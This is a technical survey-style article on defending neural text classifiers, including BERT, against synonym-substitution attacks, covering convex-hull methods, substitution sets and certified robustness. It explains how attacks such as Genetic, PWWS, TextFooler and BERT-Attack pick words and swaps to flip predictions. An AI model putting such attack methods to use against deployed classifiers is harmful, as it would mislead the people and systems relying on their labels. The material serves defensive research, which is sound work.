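# Convex-hull defenses against synonym substitution in text classifiers

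## How synonym substitution fools a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, for example marking a film review as positive or negative, or an email as spam or not spam. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary text, but in a synonym-substitution attack, an attacker can often change the label by swapping a few words for near-synonyms, even though a human reader would still take the text the same way. Convex-hull defenses are training methods meant to withstand this attack. They treat the permitted replacements for a word as the corners of a region in a geometric space, and they train the classifier to give the correct label throughout that region. The two main ones are Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE, 2020) and Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC, 2021).

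### From words to a label

These classifiers work in two stages. They first look up each word in a table and replace it with its word embedding, a list of numbers (often 300) that serve as the word's coordinates. A neural network then takes the sequence of embeddings and returns a probability for each label. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), who introduced ASCC in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, write v(x) for the embeddings of a text x and p(y | v(x)) for the probability of label y. The network may be a simple bag-of-words model, which sums or averages the embeddings, a convolutional network (CNN), which works on short runs of neighboring words, or an LSTM, which processes the words in order. It may also be BERT, a much larger model pretrained to predict hidden words. The network receives only the embeddings, so two words that mean the same to a reader are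 different inputs and may produce different outputs.

Suppose a classifier labels this invented review negative with 94% confidence: "The plot is dull, the acting is terrible, and I wanted my money back." An attacker who can submit text and see the score starts by deleting one word at a time. Deleting "plot" barely changes the score, but deleting "dull" lowers it to 80% and deleting "terrible" lowers it to 71%, so the attacker tries synonyms for "terrible" first. "Awful" only lowers the score to 93%, but "horrendous" lowers it to 66%. The attacker keeps "horrendous" and then replaces "dull" with "dreary", which lowers the score to 41%. Changing two of the fourteen words has flipped the label to positive, though a reader would find the new review slightly harsher than the original.

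Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked an LSTM by replacing words in a review that described terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors. Changing "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters" changed the prediction from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive.

### What the attacker may do

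Alzantot and colleagues assumed an attacker with black-box access, who can submit texts and see the predictions with their confidence scores but does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data. A white-box attacker knows all of these. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) formally defined the permitted changes in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Each word in the text has a substitution set, which contains the word itself and the words that may replace it. The attacker may change any number of words at once, replacing each with any member of its set. Many attacks also limit the share of words changed, or require the altered text to stay close in meaning to the original.

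All of this assumes that the permitted swaps don't change a text's true label. Alzantot and colleagues tested this by asking 20 volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated how much the altered reviews differed from the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, so they did notice the changes.

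*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) also describes attacks that work on characters or whole sentences. Dong and colleagues focus on word substitution because it usually preserves the original's grammar and meaning, whereas a spelling or grammar checker can catch many of the other edits.

### Datasets and measures

Most of the experiments use three datasets. IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, each labeled positive or negative. AG News contains news items labeled World, Sports, Business, or Science and Technology. SNLI contains sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The attacker can usually change only the hypothesis. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019)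 gives average lengths of 215 words for IMDB, 43 for AG News and 8 for SNLI. An attacker therefore has many more words to try replacing in a long review than in an eight-word hypothesis.

The two most important measures are clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and accuracy under attack, the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change the prediction. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defenses, reports both, along with the attack's success rate and the number of queries it needed. If a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack flips 60 of those 90, clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 30%, and the attack's success rate is two thirds. For an undefended LSTM on IMDB, Dong and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 88.5%, which falls to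 1.0% under the Genetic attack and 0.2% under PWWS, both described below.

### Why the attacker cannot try everything

Choices at different positions multiply, so three replaceable words with five options each give 125 versions of a sentence, and ten give almost ten million. Dong and colleagues put the average number of combinations for an IMDB review at 6¹⁰⁸, or about 10⁸⁴. This is equivalent to six options at each of 108 positions and presumably describes a typical review, since a literal mean would depend almost entirely on the few longest reviews. Jia and colleagues give a median of 10³¹ for the same dataset and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Their substitution sets exclude swaps that a language model scores as implausible in context, which may explain part of the difference. Even 10³¹ versions are too many to check exhaustively in practice, since at a billion versions a second it would take some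 300 trillion years.

Attackers therefore search selectively. Most first identify which positions in the text matter, then look for damaging replacements there. The five attacks that recur in the literature on defenses differ mainly in how they carry out these two steps.

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of 60 altered copies of the text. It picks words to replace at random, favoring those with many close neighbors in a space of word vectors adjusted so that neighbors tend to be synonyms. It draws candidate replacements from the eight nearest words, and a language model filters out those that do not fit the context. The copies that score highest for the wrong label are the most likely to become parents of the next generation, and each word in a child comes from one of its two parents. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial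 Text* (2026) describes another black-box genetic attack.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack called **PWWS**. The attack takes candidate synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and also swaps names of people or places for other names of the same type. For each word, it finds the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label, then multiplies that drop by a weight for how strongly the prediction depends on the original word. It makes the replacements in descending order of this product until the predicted label changes.

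**TextFooler**, the attack by Jin and colleagues, ranks words by how far the score falls when it deletes each one, as in the invented example. It then considers up to 50 neighbors of a word, taken from the same adjusted vectors that Genetic uses. It keeps a neighbor if it has the same part of speech as the original word and a separate model scores the altered sentence as close in meaning to the original.

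The black-box version of the attack in *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) ranks a document's sentences first and then the words within them, again by deletion. Only one of the attack's five possible edits replaces a word with another, chosen from its five nearest neighbors in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. The other four alter characters, for instance turning "foolish" into "fo0lish". Ordinary synonym lists don't include such misspellings, so a result against the full attack measures more than resistance to synonym substitution.

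*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking each one and measuring how much the classifier's score drops. To find replacements for a word, it gives BERT the whole sentence and takes the most probable words at that position, so the candidates depend on the context rather than on a fixed list. BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack has to remove antonyms with a dictionary.

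Li and colleagues also compared their attack with two of the others on a BERT classifier for IMDB whose clean accuracy was 90.9%.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

The Genetic row is based on only 50 reviews, compared with 1,000 for the others, so its exact value is less reliable. Still, a few hundred queries were enough to fool a strong classifier on most reviews, because TextFooler and BERT-Attack, like PWWS and TextBugger, are greedy. They choose a replacement for one word at a time and do not revisit earlier choices. An attacker needs only one combination that works, and with 50 candidates per word, trying every replacement once in a 208-word review takes 10,400 queries, a negligible fraction of the possible combinations.

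### Why the defender cannot train on everything

The number of combinations makes the defender's task much harder than the attacker's, because the model should classify all of them correctly. The obvious remedy is data augmentation, which means generating altered texts, giving them the original labels and adding them to the training set. Alzantot and colleagues tried this with 1,000 successful attacks on IMDB. The retrained model classified nearly all of those 1,000 correctly, but it had not learned to ignore that kind of change in general and was no more robust on test reviews.

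Ren and colleagues, however, found that adding PWWS examples to the training data improved robustness. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, augmentation raised accuracy on adversarial substitutions from 8% to only 35% on IMDB and from 41% to 71% on SNLI. The larger gain on SNLI is consistent with its shorter texts, since a modest number of samples covers far more of the possible combinations of substitutions for a short hypothesis than for a long review.

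Adversarial training replaces the fixed supply of altered texts with a search that runs during training, against the model as it currently stands. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem for images. For word substitution it becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\hat{x}\in B(x)} L(\theta,\hat{x},y)\right]$$

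Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a text with correct label y, and B(x) is the set of all texts that permitted substitutions can produce from x. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and 𝔼 is an average over the data. The inner "max" searches for the altered text on which the current model has the highest loss. The outer "min" adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that text. Training alternates between the two, so the altered texts change as the model's weaknesses change.

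### Why the search moved into embedding space

With images, the inner search can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to raise the loss. The search takes a small step in that direction, returns to the permitted region if it has left it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that the inner search is reliable in practice. This evidence is limited to small pixel changes and doesn't establish whether a search over synonyms is as reliable.

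Words cannot be changed in such small steps. A text is a sequence of discrete choices, with no word a hundredth of the way from "dull" to "dreary", so the loss has no gradient with respect to the words themselves. The outer step can still use gradients because the parameters are ordinary numbers. Running one of the five attacks afresh on every training text would be possible in principle but slow. The Genetic attack took 43.5 seconds on average for each successful attack on a film review.

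Word embeddings, however, are continuous, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them. A search can follow this gradient with little computation on every training example. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow perturbed the word embeddings instead of the words.

A gradient search over embeddings usually stops at a point that is not the embedding of any word, and moving that point to the nearest real word can undo much of the attack's effect. Li and colleagues tested such an attack as a baseline for TextBugger, taking one gradient step on the embeddings and then moving to the nearest words. It fooled an LSTM on 31.5% of IMDB reviews, while the white-box version of TextBugger succeeded on 86.7%. TextBugger could also misspell words, so the comparison isn't clean, but fooling a classifier with a point in embedding space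 is evidently different from fooling it with a real sentence. Designing a defense that trains on such points means choosing which region around a word to search, such as a ball, a box or a convex hull, and how closely the points in it should resemble real substitutions.

### Empirical and certified robustness

If the inner search in the min-max formula finds the maximum, a low loss on the worst permitted text means a low loss on all of them. A gradient search does not prove that it has found the worst text, and a model may have learned to resist only the points that a weak search finds. DNE and ASCC are therefore empirical defenses in the classification of Li and colleagues, which means that the evidence for them is their accuracy under particular attacks. That accuracy can only overstate how many inputs are safe from every permitted substitution, since a better attack may break inputs that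 earlier attacks did not.

Certified robustness is a proof that no substitution in a stated set changes the prediction for a given input. Jia and colleagues obtain it by computing limits on the values each layer could take under any permitted combination of substitutions, and carrying those limits through to the loss. If even the upper limit on the loss corresponds to a correct prediction, the input is certified without enumerating all 10³¹ reviews. The limits may be loose, so an input that fails the test may still be robust. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The proof covers only the stated substitutions, so if "dreary" is not on the list for "dull", a certified model may still fail on the invented review.

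## Choosing which words count as substitutes

A convex-hull defense can be no better than its list of substitutes. A missing word leaves a gap in the protection. If the list wrongly includes "lively" as a substitute for "dull", training pushes the classifier to give the same label to reviews with opposite meanings. DNE and ASCC both use the substitution sets of Alzantot and colleagues as adapted by Jia and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues left building better sets to future work.

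### Pulling synonyms together and antonyms apart

The sets start from GloVe, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Synonyms do, but so do antonyms, since "expensive" and "inexpensive" both turn up next to "restaurant" and "hotel". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected this by adjusting the finished vectors with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. They give these nearest neighbors before and after:

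| Word | Plain GloVe | After counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Counter-fitting moves the vectors to minimize a sum of three penalties. With the settings that Mrkšić and colleagues used, the sum is

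$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max\big(0,\,1-d(v'_u,v'_w)\big)\;+\sum_{(u,w)\in S}d(v'_u,v'_w)\;+\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\max\big(0,\,d(v'_i,v'_j)-d(v_i,v_j)\big)$$

Here v is a word's original vector and v′ its adjusted one. The distance d is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A is the list of antonym pairs, and the first term penalizes any pair closer than a right angle. S is the list of synonym pairs, and the second term penalizes any distance between the two words in a pair. N(i) contains the words that were originally close to word i, and the third term penalizes any increase in their distance from it, which preserves the information in the GloVe vectors about words on neither list.

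The lists held 31,828 synonym pairs from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and 12,802 antonym pairs from PPDB and WordNet. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the resulting vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The rank correlation between the vectors' similarities and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet's antonyms alone raised it to 0.52 and PPDB's synonyms alone to 0.46, so separating antonyms improved the correlation more than bringing synonyms together.

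Counter-fitting is much less effective at separating related words that are neither synonyms nor antonyms, because no term in its objective pushes them apart. Afterward, "London" and "BBC" are still among the nearest neighbors of "British", and "afford" is near "expensive" despite being a different part of speech. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), which presents a later method, also points out that counter-fitting moves each pair without considering its relation to other words. Moving a word toward a synonym can therefore place it near an unrelated word.

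### From vectors to substitution sets

A word's substitutes are up to eight of its nearest neighbors in the counter-fitted space, provided they lie within a fixed distance. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), who introduced DNE in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, describe a different order, choosing the eight neighbors in GloVe and then applying counter-fitting. Taken literally, this would put "cheaper" on the list for "expensive". They also write that they follow Jia and colleagues, so the difference is probably just in the wording.

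The defense uses the counter-fitted vectors only to choose a word's substitutes. The corners of the hull are the classifier's own embeddings of the word and its substitutes. Two words that are almost identical in the counter-fitted space may be much farther apart in the classifier's embedding space.

Jia and colleagues also keep the sets fixed by defining each one relative to the original text, and they allow only one replacement per position. In the original attack, each replacement changed which further replacements were available, and an attacker could replace the same word repeatedly, moving further from its original meaning each time.

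Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 have no substitutes. The hull of such a word is a single point, and a classifier can become more robust by relying on words that the attacker isn't allowed to change. Jia and colleagues recognized this problem for words outside the vocabulary and deleted them from the IMDB reviews, because relying on them would not be a valid strategy in general. The same problem presumably applies to words in the vocabulary that have no substitutes.

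### Filtering by context

A neighbor that works in one sentence may be nonsense in another, hence the language-model filter in the Genetic attack. In the version of Jia and colleagues, the language model estimates how probable a passage is, taking the word together with the six words on either side. A substitute passes if

$$\log P(\text{passage with substitute}) \;\ge\; \log P(\text{original passage}) - 5$$

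If the logarithm is natural, a substitute fails only when it makes the passage more than about 148 times less probable. Zhou and colleagues report that the filter still removes 65% of candidates on average. At that rate, a word with eight substitutes would keep about three, and the number of combinations for a text with ten such words would fall from 3.5 billion to about a million.

The filter has a large effect on measured robustness. Zhou and colleagues ran the Genetic attack with and without it on 1,000 test examples per dataset. Removing the filter lowered the accuracy under attack of an undefended bag-of-words model on AG News from 57.6% to 17.2%, and that of an LSTM trained on random synonym replacements on IMDB from 40.5% to 8.1%. Two papers can therefore report very different accuracies under the Genetic attack for equally robust models if only one uses the filter. Dong and colleagues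 applied the filter to Genetic but not to PWWS, so some of the difference between their results for the two attacks may come from the filter.

Substitutes that pass the filter can still be poor. Jia and colleagues show reviews that the Genetic attack altered, in which "worst writing" became "toughest writing", "beautiful movie" became "handsome movie" and "bad Christmas movie" became "wicked Christmas movie". In one review, a "creepy guy" whom "you just can't get past" became a "terrifying buddy" whom "you only can't get last". This is partly because the filter checks each substitute with the surrounding words unchanged, so two replacements that pass separately may make no sense together.

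Jia and colleagues used the filter only when testing. They trained against every neighbor so that the classifier would not specialize in the substitutions that one particular language model allows. Dong and colleagues likewise define a word's hull by its substitution set alone, so "past" has the same hull in "the distant past" as in "get past". Training therefore covers some substitutions that no sensible attacker would make in the given sentence.

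### WordNet, HowNet and BERT

Lexical databases don't list words as synonyms merely because they occur in similar contexts, but a substitute taken from one can still have the wrong sense. WordNet groups synonyms by sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of "recommend". When it means expressing a good opinion, its only synonym is "commend", while "urge" and "advocate" belong to the sense of pushing for something. An attack that merges the two lists can turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it".

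Chiang and Lee measured how often this happens in PWWS. They examined 4,140 altered AG News texts that had fooled a BERT classifier and used an automatic tool to identify the sense of each original word. Of 26,600 replacements, about 20% matched that sense and 75% belonged to a different one. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a different tense. The tool makes mistakes, so these shares are approximate. They also describe successful attacks rather than WordNet as a whole, and attacks that select words for the damage they do may well use the worst entries on a list.

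HowNet, another lexical database, describes words by small units of meaning called sememes, and an attacker can treat words with the same sememes as interchangeable. An attacker can instead use BERT, as in BERT-Attack, to propose substitutes for a word in a particular sentence. BERT can either fill in a blank where the word was or predict the word again from the intact sentence.

Chiang and Lee compared candidate substitutes from BERT with those from counter-fitted GloVe. For words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News texts, they took the top 30 candidates from each source and used WordNet to sort them by kind. The table shows the average number of each kind among the 30.

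| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted GloVe | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, blank | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, intact sentence | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting kept antonyms out and found the most synonyms, but only about one word in 30 was a synonym. This figure probably understates the quality of the lists in DNE and ASCC, which stop at eight neighbors and impose a distance limit. WordNet is also a strict standard. "Endorse" is in neither of the lists for "recommend" above, though most readers would accept it in a film review. But Chiang and Lee judged the words in the last column to be mostly unrelated to the original, so WordNet's strictness is unlikely to explain all of the result.

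No source of synonyms is clearly best. A model trained on one list can lose some of its protection if the attacker chooses substitutes from another.

### Whether the substitutes keep meaning and grammar

Alzantot and colleagues found that 92.3% of their volunteers' responses matched the original sentiment of an altered review. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, got a less favorable result when they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They asked about meaning directly because, they argued, people may call two texts "similar" just because few words differ. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Genetic 2.70, both below the 4 they set as the minimum for an acceptable attack.

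The Genetic attack's lower rating is surprising because it required closer word vectors than TextFooler did. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler benefited from its additional check on the meaning of the whole sentence. The two attacks were also tested on different classifiers and only partly the same datasets, so the comparison is loose. But if their explanation is right, tightening the distance limit on individual words is not enough to make a list of substitutes reliable.

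Morris and colleagues also ran the texts through LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker. Across both attacks, 38% of the altered texts contained new errors, and for TextFooler alone, 50% did. They then built a stricter version of TextFooler with higher similarity thresholds and a grammar check at every step. Its success rate was below 20%, compared with over 80% for the original. Much of the apparent weakness of undefended classifiers therefore came from substitutions that a careful reader would reject. Adding the original TextFooler's examples to the training data also lowered the model's accuracy, while adding the stricter version's examples did not.

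The ratings of 2.70 and 92.3% are compatible, because a review can change in meaning and still be clearly negative. A defense only needs substitutions to preserve the label, but sometimes they don't. In one positive review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its prediction to negative, and many readers would also call the edited review negative. Training on this text with its old label would teach the classifier something false.

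The 92.3% figure is also less reassuring for hull defenses than for the attack. The volunteers read reviews in which the attack had changed some of the words, but DNE and ASCC train on inputs in which every word with substitutes can change at once. Small shifts in meaning that are harmless individually may add up across a review.

### Merging synonyms into one code

A defender who trusts the list can use a simpler defense than a hull and give a word and its substitutes the same embedding. Swapping them then has no effect on the classifier. However, synonymy is not transitive. A can be a synonym of B, and B of C, without A being a synonym of C. "Fine" can mean "good" or "thin", "thin" can mean "weak", and a "weak" film is a bad one. Even without ambiguous words, distances accumulate along a chain of synonyms. If each of n links is at most ε long, the ends may be nε apart.

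To make every listed swap harmless, the defender has to merge whole chains of substitutes into single groups. Jia and colleagues calculated that this would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary in the same group, with "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible" among them.

Dong and colleagues tried such a grouping on IMDB as a baseline for ASCC. Its accuracy was 71.3% both on clean reviews and under attack. The two figures must be equal because a permitted substitution cannot change the classifier's input. ASCC reached 82.5% on clean reviews, 11.2 points higher, and 79.0% under the Genetic attack. However, the 71.3% is guaranteed against every substitution in the sets, while the 79.0% was measured against one attack. Grouping even compares well with some purpose-built certified defenses. Jia and colleagues' IMDB models had certified accuracies of 74.2% (CNN), 68.9% (bag-of-words)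 and 63.0% (LSTM).

The Synonym Encoding Method of Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, merges words more selectively. It goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word and gives each a code as follows:

1. If the word already has a code, skip it.
2. Otherwise, find up to ten neighbors within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted space.
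3. If any of these have codes, copy the code of the closest one. If none do, use the word itself as a new code.
4. Give the same code to every neighbor that still lacks one.

The classifier then trains normally on the codes. Because a word never changes its code, two groups that meet do not merge, which breaks up many of the long chains. The 0.5 distance limit applies to each link rather than the whole group, so some chains can still form, depending on the order in which the method visits the words. Wang and colleagues found that visiting words in random order made the defense considerably weaker than visiting them in order of frequency.

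The defended LSTM had a clean accuracy of 86.8% on IMDB, half a point below the undefended model. Its accuracy was 77.0% under the Genetic attack, 77.3% under PWWS and 72.2% under a greedy synonym attack. Unlike full grouping, the method leaves some synonyms with different codes, which an attacker can exploit. Robustness fell once the distance limit passed 0.5, because the groups then included words that were not synonyms.

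Wang and colleagues also considered whether shared codes erase distinctions that a classifier needs. They replaced 10% of the words in AG News test articles with arbitrary ones, and a CNN's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence that shared codes preserve these distinctions, because a news article usually contains many clues to its topic, and replacing words at random is different from systematically merging particular words. The small loss of clean accuracy on IMDB is more convincing, because sentiment can depend on a single adjective.

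In a convex-hull defense, each word keeps its own embedding and its own set of substitutes, and these sets may overlap. "Good" and "bad" can both be linked to "fine" through a chain of neighbors without becoming the same input, so the defender does not have to decide where to cut the chain. Chains still affect DNE, which enlarges each hull with two-hop neighbors, the substitutes of a word's substitutes.

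## Enclosing the substitutes in embedding space: ball, box or convex hull

A word and the defender's chosen substitutes form a small set of separate points in embedding space, at most nine with the sets that DNE and ASCC use. The defender encloses these points in a continuous region to make a gradient search possible. A region that is too small leaves out some of the substitutes, while one that is too large makes the classifier fit many points far from any real substitution.

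### The three regions

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* uses a ball, which allows any change to the embeddings up to a fixed length:

$$\hat{v}(x)=v(x)+r,\qquad \|r\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Here v(x) is the vector formed by joining the embeddings of all the words in a text, r is the change to that vector, and ‖r‖₂ is the length of r. The radius ε limits the change to the whole text, so a large change to one word leaves less for the others. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow rescale the embeddings so that every coordinate has the same spread across the vocabulary. Otherwise the model could make a change of length ε negligible by learning very long embeddings.

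The ball is defined without reference to synonyms and may not contain any. A radius of 5 worked well on IMDB, where the embeddings had 256 coordinates and, after rescaling, a typical length of about 16. If a change of length 5 is spread evenly over an average review (239 words), each word moves by about 0.3, or 2% of the typical embedding length. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow wanted better accuracy on ordinary text and said they did not intend the method as a defense.

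Dong and colleagues nevertheless tested a defense that put a separate ball around each word, using the best of several radii between 0.1 and 1. An LSTM trained this way on IMDB was 20.1% accurate under the Genetic attack, compared with 1.0% for an undefended model and 79.0% for ASCC. Both defenses used adversarial training, so the shape of the region probably explains much of the gap between them. The word embeddings may also contribute, because ASCC adjusts them during training, while the ball worked best with fixed ones.

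The box of Jia and colleagues does depend on the substitutes. For each coordinate j, it runs from the lowest to the highest value among the words in the substitution set S:

$$\ell_j=\min_{s\in S}v(s)_j,\qquad u_j=\max_{s\in S}v(s)_j$$

The box contains every substitute, but it lets the coordinates vary independently, so a point in the box for "dull" may combine the first coordinate of "dreary" with the second coordinate of "boring". The amount of extra space depends on how the words line up with the axes. If a word at (0,0) has one substitute at (2,2), the box is a square of area 4. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees reduces the box to the line segment between the two words.

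The convex hull contains only weighted averages of the substitutes:

$$\mathrm{conv}(S)=\Big\{\sum_{s\in S}w_s\,v(s)\;:\;w_s\ge 0,\;\sum_{s\in S}w_s=1\Big\}$$

Putting all the weight on one word gives that word's embedding, and equal weights give the average of the embeddings in the set. Rotating the axes rotates the hull without changing its shape.

For a whole text, the region is the product of its words' hulls, so each position can take any point in its own hull regardless of the others. The corners of this product have an actual word at every position and represent the permitted versions of the text. The defender never has to list these versions. For an IMDB review with 6¹⁰⁸ of them, 648 weights (six at each of 108 positions) can describe any point in the region.

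This product allows every word to change at once. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, instead considered an attacker who can make at most δ substitutions. They rejected a box around the inputs because it would include texts in which every word had changed. Their region is a single convex hull for the whole sentence. They take each version p of the sentence x that differs by one substitution, and use as a corner the point

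$$z=x+\delta\,(p-x)$$

With δ = 2, a sentence with two substitutions is the midpoint of two such corners, so the hull contains it. But the corners no longer correspond to sentences. With δ = 3, for example, each corner moves a word three times the distance to its synonym. Dong and colleagues group this method with Jia and colleagues' box, but Huang and colleagues use boxes only after the network's first layer.

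### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, v₁ and v₂. A word lies at (0,0) and its two substitutes at (2,0) and (0,2).

| Region | Shape | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Triangle with a word at each corner | 2 |
| Box | Square from (0,0) to (2,2) | 4 |
| Smallest enclosing ball | Circle around (1,1) with radius √2 | 6.28 |

The circle in the table is the smallest that contains all three words, but it is not centered on any of them. A circle centered on the original word, as in adversarial training with a ball, would need a radius of 2 and an area of 12.57 to include both substitutes.

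Suppose the classifier computes a score from the embedding and is correct when the score is positive. If the score is 3 − v₁ − v₂, the three words score 3, 1 and 1, and no point in the triangle scores below 1, so the classifier is correct for every substitution and throughout the hull. But the corner of the box at (2,2), which also lies on the circle, scores −1. Training on either region would therefore change a classifier that was already robust.

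The hull can have the same problem. If the score is 1 − 2v₁v₂, every word scores 1, because each has at least one zero coordinate. The point (1,1), halfway between the two substitutes, lies in the hull and scores −1. No word has that embedding, so an attacker who can only substitute words cannot produce this error.

### Proving robustness with a box

A box contains many unnecessary points, but it makes it easy to calculate the layer-by-layer limits behind Jia and colleagues' certificates. The method is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rules for the most common layers. For a linear layer Wv + b, let μ be the center of the input box and r its half-widths. The output box has the center and half-widths

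$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| is the matrix W with every weight made positive. The sign doesn't matter for the width because each input can vary in either direction. The other common step is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to the lower and upper limits gives the new limits.

In the example, the box has center (1,1) and half-widths (1,1). The score 3 − v₁ − v₂ therefore has center 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and half-width 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies between −1 and 3. Because the lower limit is negative, IBP cannot certify the word. The calculation is exact for this one layer, since the corner (2,2) scores −1, so the failure comes entirely from replacing the triangle with a square.

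The calculation starts with one box for each word in the text. If the resulting lower limit on the final score is positive, the text is certified against every combination of listed substitutions. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the Genetic attack took over 3 hours on the same reviews.

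### Why the limits loosen with depth

With more than one layer, IBP can fail even when the classifier is correct throughout the box. Take a network with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(v₁ − v₂) and h₂ = ReLU(v₂ − v₁), and the score 3 − h₁ − h₂. On the same box, IBP proceeds as follows:

1. Each difference has center 0 and half-width 2, so it lies between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2.
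3. The score lies between 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and 3.

In fact, h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, because one difference is the negative of the other. The lowest score anywhere in the box is 1. IBP records the range of each unit but not the relationship between them, so it allows a combination that cannot occur.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express this loss exactly for two linear layers with no ReLU between them. The true half-widths of the output are |W₂W₁|r, but IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. Positive and negative terms can cancel in the product W₂W₁, but IBP prevents this by taking the absolute value of each layer's matrix before multiplying. Mao and colleagues prove that in a linear network with random initial weights, the ratio of the true width to the computed one shrinks exponentially with depth. It also shrinks as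 the layers get wider, but more slowly.

Gowal and colleagues avoid the problem at the last layer by bounding the difference between label scores directly. They combine the subtraction with the final linear layer instead of bounding each score separately and then subtracting. The earlier layers still lose information. LSTMs are particularly affected because they process a review one word at a time, in a long chain of calculations. For BERT, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no certified accuracy because the bounds became too loose to use.

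### Training a network to fit the box

Training can make the limits much tighter. Jia and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and IBP's upper limit on the loss. For their CNN on IMDB, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy under Genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

True robust accuracy lies between the two figures in each row. After training with IBP, the two figures nearly coincide, so the certified figure is close to the true one. After data augmentation, the range is too wide to be informative. Mao and colleagues likewise found, on images, that training methods without IBP barely tighten the limits. IBP is therefore unlikely to give a useful certificate for a model trained on a convex hull, even if the model is robust.

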